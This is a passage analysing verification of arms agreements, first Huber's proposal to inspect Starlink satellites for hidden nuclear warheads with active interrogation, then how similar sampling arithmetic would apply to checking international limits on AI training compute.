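Avenhaus gives an inspector two aims: to deter violations and to quickly detect any that still occur. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) calculates a separate figure for each aim. The 1967 treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no provisions for checking compliance. Huber proposes inspector spacecraft that would fire a weak beam of high-energy photons at a satellite and look for the neutrons that a warhead would give off.

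The study uses SpaceX's Starlink network, with 7,852 satellites in steady operation, as its test case. Inspecting every satellite within five years, with a 90% chance of recognising a warhead, would take 69 spacecraft that follow their targets around the Earth. Inspecting a random tenth of the satellites would still take about 17 spacecraft, a quarter as many, because some satellites are in orbits that are slow to reach. One spacecraft of a more advanced design, which inspects satellites as it flies past, could cover nearly all of the sample.

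With a 10% sample, each hidden warhead has a 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% chance of discovery. A country that hides five therefore runs a risk of

1 − 0.91^5 = 37.6%

If the inspectors find nothing, however, they can be only 43% confident that there are no more than five warheads. Huber gets this figure by assuming that every possible number of warheads, from none to one in every satellite, was equally likely before the inspections. An inspector who started out thinking that there were either no warheads or five, with equal probability, would end up 62% confident that there were none. Unlike the violator's risk of being caught, the inspectors' confidence depends on what they believed beforehand.

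Huber thinks the violator's risk "may be fully sufficient to deter", but does not estimate the gain from cheating or the penalty for being caught. If a violator who is caught also loses the gain, a 37.6% risk of discovery is enough only when the gain is less than about 0.6 times the penalty. The risk depends on how many warheads count as a serious violation. It is 9% for one warhead, 61% for ten and 99% for fifty.

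About one harmless satellite in 1,000 would fail the first test, or roughly eight in the whole network. An inspector would then check these false alarms again, moving closer or using a higher dose, and look for a different signal, gamma rays from a continuing chain of fissions.

### What an AI agreement would have to fix

According to Huber, anyone designing a verification system has to choose the smallest violation it must detect, the probability of detecting it and the time allowed. Daley says a limit on training compute requires the same three choices. The table applies the IAEA's formula to 20 million H100s and a forbidden run that lasts 30 days, assuming that inspecting any chip used in the run would reveal the run.

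| Smallest run that matters (FLOPs) | Inspections a month for an 80% chance of a miss | For a 50% chance | For a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 11,600 | 35,900 | 119,000 |
| 10^25 | 1,160 | 3,590 | 11,900 |
| 10^26 | 116 | 360 | 1,190 |

Accepting an 80% chance of missing a violation, rather than 10%, reduces inspection work about as much as a tenfold increase in the size of the smallest training run the checks are meant to detect. Negotiators could therefore trade one against the other, as long as they agreed on how many chips exist.

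The time allowed for detection matters just as much. Suppose the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOPs within its first ten days, and chips log one snapshot every ten days on average, as Shavit proposes. Many of the chips would not yet have logged anything, so inspectors would need to carry out about 32,000 inspections in those ten days. Because they would not know when a run had started, they would have to keep up that pace, about eight times the monthly figure in the table, all the time.

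Inspectors have less time to detect cheating on an AI agreement than on a nuclear one. A state that steals plutonium still needs days or months to turn it into bomb parts, and inspectors can use that time to detect the theft. A finished AI model needs no such conversion, so the time allowed for detection has to start when training starts. Daley likewise writes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it finds a run only after someone has copied the model.

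The smallest training run that matters is also harder to set than the IAEA's significant quantity. The IAEA's figure for plutonium was 8 kg in both 2001 and 2022, but the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, as Magic's fiftyfold saving showed. Some gains in ability now come from giving a model more computing time when it answers, which a limit on training does not cover. An agreement would therefore need a procedure for revising the minimum run size. It would also need a rule for adding up the parts of a run split among several companies or countries.

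Each revision would give opponents another chance to call the agreement unverifiable. To avoid this, Daley proposes that both sides test detection methods together before they commit to positions, using agreed assumptions about how a cheater would behave. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested methods for detecting nuclear explosions before governments agreed on the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks an AI version would have to work in short cycles, perhaps starting with separate national or unofficial exercises.
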